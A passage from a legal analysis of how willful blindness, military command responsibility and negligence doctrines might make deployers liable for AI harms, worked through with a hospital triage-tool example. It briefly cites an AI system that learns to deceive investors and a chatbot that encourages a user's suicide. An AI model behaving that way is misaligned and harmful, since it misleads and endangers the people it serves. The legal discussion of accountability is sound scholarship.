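The traditional justification for the doctrine is that the willfully blind are just as culpable as those who know. Justice Anthony Kennedy, the lone dissenter in *Global-Tech*, doubted this. He asked whether a lawyer who avoids learning that his client is lying on the witness stand is as culpable as one who knowingly arranges the lie. Even if he is, Kennedy thought, willful blindness is not knowledge, and judges should not stretch a statute that requires knowledge because they find another state of mind equally bad. A jury can infer knowledge if a defendant's evasions suggest that he knew.

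Kennedy cited the legal philosopher David Luban for the possibility that culpability depends on a person's reasons for staying ignorant. In *Contrived Ignorance* (1999), Luban distinguishes foxes from ostriches. A fox plans to do wrong and arranges his ignorance as an alibi. He is at least as blameworthy as someone who knows. An ostrich avoids the truth because it would force an unpleasant choice on her, and her blameworthiness depends on what she would have done if she had known. Hospital managers are foxes if they mean to run the tool without review whatever a test might show, and prevent testing so that they can claim ignorance. They are ostriches if they would pay for human review after a bad result but avoid testing because they dread having to ask for the money.

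The philosopher Alexander Sarch also thinks that only some willfully ignorant people are as culpable as those who know. In *Criminally Ignorant* (2019), he argues that this depends mainly on how seriously they breached a duty to inform themselves before acting. On this view, Kennedy's lawyer may be less culpable than someone who knows, because his job gives him some reason not to interrogate his client. A hospital that strongly suspects its tool is endangering patients is more likely to be as culpable as if it knew, since it could find out for $200,000 and has no comparable reason not to.

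Sarch's approach is probably easier to apply to a company. A court sorting foxes from ostriches would have to decide what a group of managers would have done with a test result they never saw, which the managers themselves may not know. It could more easily establish what the test would have cost and how much harm was at stake. The legal tests leave out most of these considerations. Under *Heredia*, an innocent motive for deliberately avoiding the truth is no excuse, so a sympathetic ostrich and a calculating fox can both count as knowing.

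### Four versions of the hospital

Suppose again that the hospital is in the bad case, where the triage tool misses one emergency per 1,000 patients, and that a claim against the hospital requires proof that it knew this. Four versions of the hospital show how *Global-Tech* would apply.

| What the hospital did | Believed the bad case was highly probable? | Acted deliberately to avoid learning? |
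|---|---|---|
| Never thought of testing | No | No |
| Saw a vendor's warning and did nothing | Doubtful: depends on the warning | Probably not |
| Cancelled a test on its lawyer's advice | Doubtful: depends on why it ordered the test | Yes, if the aim was to avoid the result |
| Switched off logging | Doubtful: depends on what it already suspected | Yes, if the aim was to avoid a record of misses |

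For the hospital that received the warning, much depends on what the vendor wrote. Suppose the vendor reported poor results at hospitals with similar patients, and that such a warning is nine times as likely to reach a hospital in the bad case as one in the probable case. Managers who had put the chance of the bad case at 5% should now put it at about 32%, which is alarming but hardly a high probability. If the vendor had instead tested the tool on this hospital's own records and found ten misses in 10,000, managers who read and believed the report would have something close to actual knowledge.

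The second requirement, active avoidance, is harder to meet because the *Global-Tech* majority held that indifference is not enough. Lower courts have sometimes been less strict. In a non-precedential ruling, the Ninth Circuit (2016) held that a jury could treat a failure to inquire as deliberate ignorance. But strangers had offered that defendant $200 to unload unidentified cargo from a boat and driven him for hours to a deserted beach at midnight, and people in the van had talked audibly about unloading marijuana. A vendor's bulletin is a much weaker warning. The hospital would face a greater risk of liability under the Model Penal Code, which does not require avoidance, or in Canada if the managers saw that they ought to investigate and chose not to.

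Cancelling a test is a deliberate act. If the lawyer advised that a bad result would look terrible in court, the hospital acted to avoid learning the result, and the *Global-Tech* test has no exception for people who do so on legal advice. If the lawyer was concerned that the test would misuse patient records, not learning the result was only a side effect. Whether the first requirement is met depends on why the hospital had ordered the test. The managers may have expected the tool to pass if the test was a routine check, but they may well have expected it to fail if they ordered the test after three reports of missed heart attacks. The cancellation is some evidence of what they believed, but it is not conclusive, because a cautious lawyer might advise against the test even if the chance of a damaging result were small.

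The hospital without logs most resembles Aimster. If logging was off by default and the hospital never switched it on, it probably had no suspicion to avoid confirming. If it switched logging off the week after a cardiologist complained, a jury could infer that it believed there was a problem and avoided confirming it. If the hospital says it was protecting patients' privacy, Posner's reasoning suggests asking whether privacy required it to remain ignorant of the misses, when it could perhaps have removed patients' names and kept a count.

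### Deployers that suspect nothing

All these versions of the doctrine require suspicion, so a deployer that suspects nothing is not willfully blind, however easily it could have discovered the danger. If anything, the doctrine discourages suspicion, because a manager who starts to suspect the tool must then investigate it, stop using it or risk being treated as having known about the danger.

The hospital's $200,000 evaluation is worth running once the chance of the bad case exceeds about 1.3%, because a 1.3% chance of saving $15 million is worth $200,000. Above about 7.4%, the hospital should introduce human review even if it never runs the evaluation, because the expected harm that review prevents then exceeds its $3 million cost. *Global-Tech* gives no percentage for a "high probability". If it means more likely than not, the doctrine does not apply until the managers put the chance above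 50%, far above the 7.4% at which they should have introduced review.

A hospital could ensure that suspicion rarely arises by giving nurses no way to report the tool's mistakes and assigning nobody to read the vendor's bulletins. Managers who do this because they already believe the tool is dangerous are willfully blind, but managers who do it before they suspect anything in particular do not meet the first requirement for willful blindness. The law faces a similar problem with military commanders who avoid finding out what their troops are doing. A duty to test would cover this hospital, because failing to test would be a fault even if nobody there suspected a problem.

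## The view that deployers should be judged as military commanders are

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a court can convict a military commander whose soldiers murder prisoners, even if nobody told him about the murders. He must have had effective control over the soldiers, known of their crimes or had the required reason to know, and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. Some lawyers would apply this doctrine to deployers of AI systems because they, like commanders, are in charge of something whose individual acts they do not choose. Others would borrow only its knowledge standard.

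Courts have disagreed since 1945 about whether a commander is guilty when his ignorance is his own fault. The answer determines how the doctrine would treat a hospital that never tested its triage tool or never gave nurses a way to report mistakes.

### From Manila to My Lai

General Tomoyuki Yamashita commanded Japanese forces in the Philippines from October 1944 until he surrendered in September 1945. An American military commission tried him on a charge, summarized by Justia, of failing to control his troops, "permitting them to commit" atrocities against civilians and prisoners of war. The charge did not allege that he had ordered the atrocities or even known of them. The commission sentenced him to death on 7 December 1945, and his captors executed him eleven weeks later, according to the International Crimes Database's *Yamashita v. Styer*. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to intervene.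 The Court said that he had an "affirmative duty" to take such measures as were within his power to protect prisoners and civilians, in a passage reprinted in *United States, In re Yamashita*, a case study by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC).

The military commission that tried Yamashita thought it would be absurd to call a commander a murderer because one of his soldiers commits a murder. But it said he may be criminally liable if murder and rape are widespread and he makes no effective attempt "to discover and control" them. It did not make clear what Yamashita had to have known. The United Nations War Crimes Commission suggested that crimes on such a scale were evidence either that he knew or that he had failed in a duty to find out, and it admitted that the law still needed clarifying. In its *Čelebići* appeal judgment of 2001, the International Criminal Tribunal for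 the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) reviewed the post-war cases and took the military commission to mean that eleven months of widespread atrocities had given Yamashita enough notice to require him to investigate.

American tribunals at Nuremberg decided two more cases in 1948. In the *High Command* case, against senior German officers, the judges refused to convict anyone merely for his place in the chain of command. A commander who had not ordered a crime was guilty only if his neglect showed a "wanton, immoral disregard" of his subordinates' actions that amounted to acquiescence. The *Hostages* tribunal was harsher. Field Marshal Wilhelm List had received reports of his troops' crimes in the occupied Balkans and did not ask for fuller ones. The judges held that the commander of an occupied territory who "fails to require and obtain complete information" is guilty of dereliction of duty.

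Two post-war cases involved businesses. Karl Mummenthey, an SS officer, managed enterprises that used concentration-camp prisoners as labour, and he pleaded ignorance of some of what went on in them. The tribunal answered that "it was his duty to know". A court told the steelmaker Hermann Röchling that he had a duty to keep himself informed about the treatment of deported workers. The ICTY pointed out that the courts that spoke of a duty to know had also found that the defendants had information, so these phrases may not imply a duty to investigate without any warning. Mummenthey knew the facts he denied knowing, and Röchling could not have missed the prisoners' uniforms when he inspected his works.

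Under the US Army's 1956 field manual, a commander was responsible for war crimes if he knew or should have known of them, "through reports received by him or through other means". The Army did not hold Captain Ernest Medina to that standard. In March 1968, soldiers of his company killed hundreds of villagers at My Lai in Vietnam. At his court-martial in 1971, the military judge instructed the jurors that Medina was responsible for failing to stop the killings only if he actually knew that his men were committing them or were about to, and that being nearby was not enough. The jurors acquitted him.

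### What counts as a reason to know

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) set out a compromise. Under Article 86(2), superiors are responsible for failing to take all feasible measures against a subordinate's breach if they knew of it or "had information which should have enabled them to conclude" that he was committing or about to commit one. The ICTY's 1993 statute uses a shorter phrase, "knew or had reason to know". The UN Secretary-General's report on the statute, quoted in the ICTY's *Individual Criminal Responsibility*, called this liability "imputed responsibility or criminal negligence", which suggests that careless ignorance would be enough.

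According to the tribunal's summary of their judgment, *The Prosecutor v. Tihomir Blaskic* (2000), the judges who tried Tihomir Blaškić, a Croat commander in central Bosnia, held that a commander's ignorance must count against him if it results from negligence in carrying out his duties.

The *Čelebići* appeal judges rejected this approach less than a year later. Their case concerned a prison camp where guards had abused and killed detainees in 1992. The prosecution argued that a commander has reason to know of crimes if he lacks information only because he seriously neglected his duty to obtain it. The judges replied that the statute punishes a failure to prevent or punish crimes, not a failure to find out about them. A commander who does not set up a monitoring system may face military discipline but is not necessarily criminally liable. They made an exception for a commander who had the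 means to find out and deliberately did not, which resembles willful blindness. In 2004, the judges in Blaškić's own appeal said that *Čelebići* had settled the question and that the trial judges' interpretation had to be corrected, according to *Had reason to know standard*, a collection of rulings published by the IRMCT, the ICTY's successor body.

Once a commander has information, however, the *Čelebići* standard is easy to satisfy. The information need not mention any particular crime. Information that some of his soldiers are violent or unstable, or were drinking before a mission, may be enough. He need not even have read it, because the judges required only that it was available to him. Recklessness, by contrast, requires awareness of the risk. Under *Čelebići*, a manager could have reason to know that a system was dangerous because of a test report she never opened.

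In later rulings collected by the IRMCT, appeal judges clarified what the information must indicate. Milorad Krnojelac ran a prison where guards beat detainees. In 2003 the appeal judges held that information about beatings did not by itself give him reason to know of torture, which requires a prohibited purpose. He also had to have some information, however general, about the risk of beatings for such a purpose. In *Bagilishema* (2002), the appeal judges of the tribunal for Rwanda distinguished information about the general situation from information that a commander's own subordinates might commit crimes. By analogy, a newspaper article about errors in medical AI would not put a hospital on notice about its own triage tool. Complaints that the tool overrates the urgency of sprained ankles would not give the hospital reason to know that the tool overlooks heart attacks.

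The *Strugar* appeal (2008) dealt with how likely crimes must appear before a commander has reason to know of them. Pavle Strugar's forces attacked a hill above Dubrovnik in December 1991 and shelled the city's Old Town. The trial judges found that, before the attack, he had reason to know of a real risk that his men would shell the Old Town unlawfully, as they had done before, but thought this was not enough until the risk became "clear and strong". The appeal judges held that this was a legal error, because a commander has reason to know if he has "sufficiently alarming information" to put him on notice of a risk and justify further inquiry. This is a much lower standard than the one for willful blindness in *Global-Tech*, which requires belief in a high probability.

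The ICTY's standard is therefore strict only towards commanders who receive some information, so it may not make deployers look for problems. A hospital without a reporting system would be treated as leniently as a commander without a monitoring system, unless someone could show that it had deliberately avoided information.

### Two standards in the Rome Statute

The Rome Statute of 1998, which created the International Criminal Court (ICC), has one rule for military commanders and another for civilian superiors. Under Article 28(a), a military commander is responsible for crimes by forces under his effective control if he knew or, "owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known" about them. Under Article 28(b), any other superior is responsible only if he knew about the crimes or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them, and if they concerned activities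 within his effective responsibility and control. Both rules also require that the superior failed to take necessary and reasonable measures against the crimes.

The ICC's main case on Article 28(a) concerned Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician whose militia murdered, raped and looted in the Central African Republic in 2002 and 2003. In 2009 the judges who confirmed the charges interpreted "should have known" as a negligence standard. They said a commander must take active steps to learn what his troops are doing, even if he has no information suggesting crimes. The judges in *Čelebići* had refused to impose this duty. Bemba's trial judges did not have to decide whether the 2009 interpretation was right, because they convicted him in 2016 on the basis that he actually knew of the crimes.

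In June 2018 the Appeals Chamber reversed the conviction by three votes to two. The majority held that the conviction covered criminal acts outside the charges. It also found serious errors in the trial judges' conclusion that Bemba had not taken all necessary and reasonable measures, partly because they paid too little attention to the difficulty of controlling troops in a foreign country. Neither ground concerned the meaning of "should have known", so the duty to inquire even without any warning rests mainly on a preliminary ruling.

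The table arranges the standards from the one that demands least of the prosecutor to the one that demands most.

| Standard | Where it comes from | What the prosecutor must show about the superior |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to discover and control | *Yamashita* (1945) | Crimes were widespread and he made no effective attempt to discover and control them |
| Should have known | *Blaškić* trial (2000); Article 28(a), as interpreted in *Bemba* (2009) | He would have known if he had done his duty |
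| Had reason to know | *Hostages*, as the ICTY interpreted it; Article 86(2); *Čelebići*; *Blaškić* appeal; *Strugar* | Alarming information was available to him, even if he did not read it |
| Consciously disregarded information | Article 28(b) | Information clearly indicated the crimes and he consciously disregarded it |
| Disregard equivalent to acquiescence | *High Command* (1948) | He wantonly ignored what his subordinates were doing |
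| Actual knowledge | Medina instruction (1971) | He knew that his men were committing crimes or were about to |

Parts of this order are debatable. *Yamashita* would belong with "had reason to know" if the ICTY interpreted it correctly, and the *High Command* standard is vague enough to overlap with Article 28(b).

### Deployers as commanders

A deployer configures a system, gives it instructions, decides what it can access and relies on logs, much as a commander trains soldiers, gives them general orders, limits where they operate and relies on reports. In both cases, the harm may come from a particular act that nobody in charge chose or foresaw, so asking whether they knew about that act in advance achieves little. In the Law Commission's example of the AI system that learns to deceive investors, the question under the *Čelebići* standard would instead be whether the company had information,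 read or unread, that should have alerted it that the system might lie.

Scharf and Bazzy (2026) make the most ambitious proposal, in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*. They focus on systems that recommend targets to human officers, such as Gospel and Lavender, which the Israeli military has used in Gaza. Gospel identifies buildings, while Lavender scores people on their similarity to known militants and is reportedly wrong about one time in ten. Officers formally make the final decision, but Scharf and Bazzy argue that they often just approve the recommendation because they have little time and trust the software too much.

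Scharf and Bazzy would have courts treat such systems as "digital subordinates". A commander's duty to train subordinates would become a duty to design and test the system properly, and the duty to intervene would become a duty to monitor it and halt it when necessary. Discipline would fall on the people responsible, since software can't be disciplined. The standard would be "should have known", and deployers would have a duty to seek out reasonably available information. Scharf and Bazzy prefer this to strict liability and expect it to encourage more careful deployment.

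Scharf and Bazzy would also count developers, procurement officers and operators as commanders, because all of them influence what the system does. This is hard to reconcile with the ICTY's case law, which requires effective control, meaning the material ability to prevent or punish crimes. The *Čelebići* judges did not accept substantial influence as a substitute. An engineer who chose Lavender's training data may have greatly influenced a strike without being able to stop it. Scharf and Bazzy also treat "should have known" as the general standard for commanders, although the ICTY rejected a general duty to know. Even under the Rome Statute, a civilian engineer would ordinarily come under the more lenient Article 28(b).

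A more modest proposal comes from a US Army lawyer, Matthew Miller, in *Command Responsibility* (2021). He addresses autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Diplomats have debated for years whether the law should require "meaningful human control" over them, without agreeing on what that means. Miller's answer is that it means whatever control a commander needs in order to command responsibly. She must be able to

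- understand what the weapon can and cannot do, and explain this to her forces;
- limit at least when and where it operates; and
- investigate effectively when it does something unexpected.

Miller imagines a weapon that hunts enemy tanks but mistakes civilian vehicles for tanks slightly more often than a human would. The commander must know the tested error rate. She might then confine the weapon to stretches of road far from towns, use it when few civilians are driving, and set up roadblocks to keep civilians out. If she wants to use it in a town, she may need a human to supervise it. Similarly, the hospital could use the triage tool only for patients under forty, if tests showed that it was reliable for them, and have nurses assess everyone else.

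The commander is not liable if, despite proper testing and reasonable precautions, the weapon does something nobody could have foreseen. Miller compares this to a satellite-guided bomb that goes astray because of an unexpected fault. But she must have the incident investigated, and if the failure keeps happening and she does nothing, it is hard to call it unforeseeable. If investigators can't find the cause, she will probably have to restrict the weapon severely or stop using it. She may also be liable if she relied on her superiors' assessment of the weapon when she should have realized it was wrong. A hospital that relies on a vendor's sales brochure is in a similar position.

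The rule about first failures works well for a fault that nobody has seen before, but less well for a tool known to make mistakes at a certain rate. The hospital cannot call the triage tool's first missed emergency unforeseeable, because even in the probable case the tool misses ten a year. A second miss does not show that anything has gone wrong. The managers should be alarmed if the rate of misses is higher than the one they accepted, which they can notice only if somebody is counting.

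### Can a machine be a subordinate?

The main objections are to the doctrine's other requirements, not its knowledge standard. Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, argues that an AI system does not fit the doctrine because it is not a subordinate, commits no crime and cannot be punished. Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, also doubts that an AI system can be a subordinate or commit a crime.

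On subordination, Spadaro replies to Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias, who think that control over an autonomous weapon replicates a commander's control over soldiers. They note that a commander can withdraw the weapon, replace it, or restrict it to a certain area or period. Spadaro answers that commanders do this with all their weapons, and nobody calls other weapons subordinates. Command is a relationship between people. Soldiers have common sense and a basic morality that training can build on, and the threat of punishment can deter them.

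Part of this argument is out of date. Current AI agents take orders in ordinary language and apply general rules to situations the rules do not mention, so supervising them is more like supervising staff than aiming a gun. But this does not make them subordinates in law. The Rome Statute uses the words "forces" and "subordinates", and a court that extended those words to software would be expanding a criminal offence retroactively.

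The absence of a crime is a more serious problem. Command responsibility is derivative, meaning that the superior answers for someone else's crime. Most war crimes require intent and knowledge, which machines do not have in the legal sense. The soldier who operated the machine may also have lacked guilty intent, if he reasonably believed that it would attack only military targets. Buchan and Tsagourias argue that it should be enough if the machine performs the physical part of the crime, such as an attack on civilians. They compare the machine to a soldier who has an excuse, such as a mental disorder, but whose commander can still be guilty of failing to prevent what he did. Spadaro responds that excuses are exceptional, whereas a machine can never have a guilty mind. She is right that this is a large step, because it would extend a doctrine about failing to stop criminals to cover failing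 to stop accidents.

The objection about punishment is weaker. Spadaro argues that a commander cannot discipline a weapon or refer it to prosecutors, and so lacks the control the doctrine requires. But the ICTY described control as the ability to prevent crimes *or* punish them, and a commander who can switch a weapon off can prevent a great deal. Coco notes that the duties to prevent and to punish are distinct, so a superior can be liable for breaching either.

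An example of Coco's shows where the difficulty lies. A general sends an autonomous weapon into a city, although he knows that it has mistaken civilians for combatants before. It destroys a school and kills dozens of children and teachers. The general's knowledge would satisfy most of the standards in the table. Yet Coco finds it unclear whether he is liable as a superior, because the weapon had no criminal intent. (He might be guilty of a crime of his own, if the relevant offence can be committed recklessly.)

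The least controversial of three ways around the problem is to apply the doctrine to the people who use the machine. Spadaro explains that after a first malfunction, both the operator and his superior are on notice. If the operator then uses the weapon again with the mental state required for a war crime, the superior may be liable for not stopping him, and may have to take the weapon out of service until it is fixed. This requires no change in the law, but the superior cannot be held liable this way if the operator never has that mental state.

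Another way is to punish the superior for her own dereliction of duty, as a separate offence. Some commentators already see command responsibility this way. Coco suggests command responsibility could then become a general duty to take feasible measures against certain crimes, even where AI systems are involved, though he thinks this could require significant legal development. Punishing dereliction separately would also be fairer, because a commander who neglected to supervise a weapon would be convicted of neglect rather than of murdering civilians.

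The third is to leave the doctrine unchanged and use its standards as a model for other laws. Spadaro does something like this when she treats the case law as a guide to what superiors ought to do. They should have operators trained in how the system works and can fail, obtain reports on what it does, and give orders about where and when to use it. A legislature could similarly apply the ICTY's "had reason to know" standard to regulatory fines or claims for damages.

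Only this last approach is of any use for the hospital. A nurse who honestly misjudges a patient's condition normally commits no crime, let alone a war crime, so there would be nothing for the managers to answer for as superiors even if the tool were a person. Using the standard as a model avoids all three objections, but it also gives up some of the doctrine's authority. Courts developed these rules for people in charge of armed men in wartime, and it takes a separate argument to show that a hospital manager should be held to them. (American law does sometimes hold executives to a stricter rule, under the *Dotterweich* and *Park* decisions, without proof of what they knew.)

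### Which half of Article 28 fits a company

A company's managers are civilians, so Article 28(b) is the half whose wording fits them. The ICC could not try the company itself, because it tries only natural persons. The *Čelebići* judges did not decide whether customary law holds civilian superiors to exactly the same rules as military commanders.

Civilians are usually treated more leniently because they have less control. A commander has authority over his troops day and night, can enforce it through military discipline, and has a chain of command that is supposed to report to him, while a manager's authority over her staff is mostly limited to their work. This reason does not always apply to deployers of AI, who may have more control over a system than any general has over an army. They may be able to record everything the system does, test it on thousands of past cases and shut it down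 within minutes. An AI company that uses its own model internally has most of these powers, so the reasons behind Article 28(a) apply strongly to it, but they apply much less to a small clinic that buys a sealed product and sees only its final recommendations.

The choice of model also depends on how severe the consequences are. If a manager could go to prison, Article 28(b) is the better model, because it limits punishment to people who knew or consciously disregarded clear information. Article 28(a) is easier to defend as a model for compensation or regulatory fines. Even then, a court would have to decide how much technical understanding to expect. Coco observes that the "should have known" standard could require great foresight about how a system might malfunction, or could allow for the system's unpredictability.

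At the hospital, the two halves would often give different results. Suppose staff notice and report one miss in five, and the managers know this. The managers should then expect about one report every six months in the probable case and about ten in the bad case. They start with a 5% chance of the bad case, and each report within a given period multiplies the odds of the bad case by ten. If they receive two reports in the first three months, the chance is still only about 5.5%, because two reports are roughly as likely in either case. The chance rises to about 37% with three reports and about 85% with four.

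With four reports, managers who read them and carried on without review would probably be liable under either Article 28(a) or 28(b), because they disregarded information that clearly indicated the danger. With three, liability under Article 28(b) becomes doubtful, since a 37% chance of the bad case is hardly a clear indication. Under *Strugar*, though, three reports would be alarming enough to justify further inquiry, and under Article 28(a) the managers should have made one. With two, a plaintiff or prosecutor relying on Article 28(a) would still have a good argument, because a 5.5% chance is more than enough to make the evaluation worth its cost.

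Now suppose that the four reports arrived in a shared inbox that no manager opened. Article 28(b) would probably not apply unless the managers suspected what the reports contained and left them unopened for that reason, because people cannot consciously disregard information they have not seen. The ICTY's standard would apply because the reports were available to the managers, and Article 28(a) would apply too.

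If the hospital had given nurses no way to report misses, its managers would have received no reports. They would not be liable under Article 28(b) or the ICTY's standard unless they had deliberately avoided the information or had received some other warning. Under Article 28(a), as the *Bemba* judges interpreted it in 2009, they could still be liable, because they had a duty to find out how the tool was performing. A patient's family would make much the same argument in an ordinary negligence suit.

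## The view that deployers should answer for what they should have known

A family that sues the hospital for negligence has to prove that reasonable managers in the same position would have realized the triage tool might be dangerous and done something about it. The family does not have to prove what the hospital's managers actually noticed, suspected or avoided finding out. Most accident law already works this way, and some lawyers think the law on AI should too.

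Ayres and Balkin favour objective standards because AI systems have no intentions, and they give defamation as an example. In the United States, a public figure who sues for libel must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A chatbot that invents a bribery conviction for a senator has no such state of mind, so the senator could lose no matter how careless the chatbot's owner was. Ayres and Balkin think the malice rule should not apply, because its purpose is to keep the fear of lawsuits from silencing people, and a program has no such fear. They would instead ask whether the companies behind the chatbot took precautions such as installing filters.

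This is a good reason not to look for a guilty mind in the software. It is not a reason to ignore the minds of the deployer's managers, who do have intentions and beliefs. A better argument for an objective standard is that deployers can often find out about a danger more cheaply than anyone else. The hospital can run the triage tool on old records for $200,000, while a patient with chest pain can't test anything. If the hospital is liable for what it should have known, the job of finding out falls to the party that can do it. (Whether hospitals would actually test more is a separate question.)

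### Duty and breach

In July 2026 Lavy, Munden and colleagues published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which the Ministry of Justice backs. The statement sets out how existing law applies when AI causes harm that nobody intended. It is not law, but English judges have adopted the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* (2026).

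A claimant in negligence must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it by taking too little care, and that the breach caused her a foreseeable loss. Whether a duty exists depends largely on how close the defendant is to the person harmed. A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a law firm's summary of the statement, repeats the statement's example of a radiologist, who owes her patient a duty of care whether or not she uses an AI tool to read a scan. The tool's developer may also owe the patient a duty if it knew or should have known that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would find hard to detect. The company that built the tool's underlying general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty for uses it could not foresee.

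A hospital's position is worse than the radiologist's because English law does not let it delegate its duty to keep patients safe. In another of the statement's examples, a National Health Service trust buys a diagnostic tool with a fault that harms a patient. The trust cannot defend itself by blaming the developer. According to A&O Shearman, it could be liable even if it took all reasonable steps, and would then have to seek a contribution from the developer. If so, the trust could be liable regardless of what it should have known about the fault, which is stricter than the view this example illustrates.

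What the deployer should have known ordinarily matters mainly to breach. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) explains that a court will often have to examine how the defendant selected and tested the system, and whether it was reasonable to use AI at all. The statement says that professionals who fail to investigate a new system properly, or to oversee its outputs, are likely to be in breach. It adds that a professional can sometimes be negligent for *not* using AI, such as a radiologist who misses a cancer that an available system could have detected. Refusing to adopt new tools may therefore not protect a hospital from liability.

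Mandagere notes that the claim may not succeed if a reasonable programmer would have found it difficult to predict how the software failed. This defence would do little to help the hospital, because anyone can predict that the triage tool will miss some patients, even without knowing which ones.

### The Hand formula

How much effort a reasonable deployer would put into finding out is a harder question. American courts and scholars often start from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), in which a barge broke loose in New York Harbor, collided with a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour. The man in charge of the barge had been ashore for 21 hours. If he had been aboard, he would have noticed the leak in time for nearby tugs to save it. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability *P* that the barge would break away, the gravity *L* of the resulting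 injury, and the burden *B* of adequate precautions. An owner who leaves out a precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*.

Hand concluded that the owner should have kept someone aboard during working hours. The case applies well to deployers because the missing precaution was a person who would have noticed that something was wrong.

The formula compares the cost of a precaution with the harm that precaution would prevent, not with the total expected harm. The triage tool's expected harm is $2.9 million a year (95% of $2 million plus 5% of $20 million), but the hospital does not have to take every precaution that costs less than that.

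| Precaution | Expected cost in the first year | Expected harm prevented | Would leaving it out be negligent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review from the start | $3 million | $2.61 million | No |
| Evaluation, then review only if the result is bad | $350,000 | $900,000 | Yes |

The $350,000 is the price of the evaluation plus the expected cost of review, which the hospital has a 5% chance of having to pay. On these figures, the hospital may run the tool without review, but only if it checks whether it is in the bad case. A duty to test can therefore arise before any duty to change how the tool is used.

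One objection is that nobody knows *P*. The 5% might come from published results at other hospitals, but a new kind of system may have none. A rough guess is often enough, though, since the evaluation is worth its price if *P* is above about 1.3%.

Juries rarely see such arithmetic. They more often hear what other firms in the industry do, which is persuasive but not conclusive evidence of reasonable care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs without working radios missed the weather warnings and lost their barges in a storm. Few tug owners supplied radios, but Hand held these owners liable because a whole industry may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". Custom protects professionals better. In England, as A&O Shearman explain, professionals are not negligent if they act as a reasonable body of their profession would have acted. If respectable hospitals deploy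 triage tools without local evaluations, a hospital that does the same has a good defence, even if it would be negligent under the Hand formula.

There is no settled custom for many AI systems. According to the legal statement, courts will probably rely on industry guidance and expert evidence, and the standard will change as practice does. This makes it hard for a deployer to predict how much testing a judge will expect in five years, although the judge should apply the standard that existed when the deployer acted.

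Hindsight is a more serious problem. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked people whether a city should take precautions against a flood. Three-quarters of those who considered the question beforehand thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the expense. Among those who were told that the flood had happened, a majority judged the city negligent for not taking precautions, and instructions to guard against hindsight made no significant difference. Jurors who have heard how a patient died may think that a 5% chance of the bad case was an obvious danger. The hospital can reduce the effect of hindsight by recording its reasoning when it makes the decision, but, given the experiment's results, it probably can't eliminate it.

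### Would a test have saved the patient?

Failing to test leads to liability only if a test would have changed what the deployer did. Suppose the hospital carelessly skipped the evaluation, and a patient died after a miss. If the evaluation would have found a serious problem and led the hospital to introduce human review, which catches 90% of misses, the family can show that the patient would probably have received help in time. More probably, the evaluation would have found nothing alarming, and the hospital would have carried on as before. In that case the family loses, although the hospital was just as careless.

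If nobody counted the misses, it is difficult to find out afterwards which case the hospital was in. English courts partly address this problem through what Mandagere calls "claimant benevolence". If the defendant's own breach of duty made something hard to prove, the court judges the claimant's evidence generously and the defendant's critically. In the leading case, *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), an employer had failed to measure its workers' exposure to noise, so it was hard for the employer to argue that the noise had not been excessive. The legal statement suggests similar treatment for AI companies that fail to record inputs they ought to have recorded. It also points out that experts can fill gaps by experiment. The family's expert could run the tool on old records to do the evaluation the hospital skipped.

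In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan would make breach easier to prove. He writes about developers, who know far more about their models than the people they injure do. Independent experts may be reluctant to testify, because many of them used to work for AI companies or need the companies' permission to study their models. Ramakrishnan therefore proposes a malfunction doctrine, under which a plaintiff who proves that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way could take her case to the jury without further evidence of carelessness. The jury could find for her but would not have to.

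The proposal builds on *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which lets a jury infer negligence when an accident is of a kind that ordinarily results from negligence. Ramakrishnan suggests defining a model's malfunction either as conduct that would be a serious crime or intentional wrong if a human did it, or as a violation of a clear expectation of safety. A chatbot that encourages a user to kill himself malfunctions under both definitions.

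He acknowledges that plaintiffs who don't need to prove carelessness have less reason to investigate how a company handled the risk. He replies that they will still want such evidence to win punitive damages, and that early suits against OpenAI over suicides did allege specific failings. He also thinks it's unfair to make someone with a good claim bear extra costs so that the public can learn more.

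The doctrine would not help most patients whom the triage tool misses. Among 100 hospitals like this one, five would be in the bad case, with a total of 500 misses a year, and 95 would be in the probable case, with a total of 950. About two-thirds of the missed patients would be at hospitals where an evaluation would have changed nothing, so a miss alone is poor evidence that carelessness caused it. An error as gross as telling a patient who had stopped breathing to wait would be stronger evidence.

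### Small deployers and what statutes require

Under the Hand formula, a small clinic has to do much less. Suppose a clinic uses the same tool on 2,000 patients a year, one-fiftieth of the hospital's number. The evaluation still costs $200,000, but the expected harm it could prevent falls from $900,000 to $18,000 a year. Fifty such clinics could justify the evaluation if they shared its cost. A single clinic may not even have enough old records for a reliable result. Reasonable care for a clinic mostly means asking the developer sensible questions and acting on the answers, so it may not be liable for a danger that the developer never mentioned. A statute can address this problem by requiring developers to pass on what they know.

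Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have required deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against foreseeable discrimination and to carry out annual impact assessments. The state repealed it before it could take effect on 30 June 2026 (ArentFox Schiff, *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*). Its replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers automated systems that materially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. The bill applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) noted in May that a lawsuit by xAI could delay it.

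Under the new law, developers must tell deployers about a system's known limitations and the circumstances in which they should not use it. They must also give notice of updates that they know, or reasonably should know, are likely to affect its performance. Deployers must

- tell people that they use such a system;
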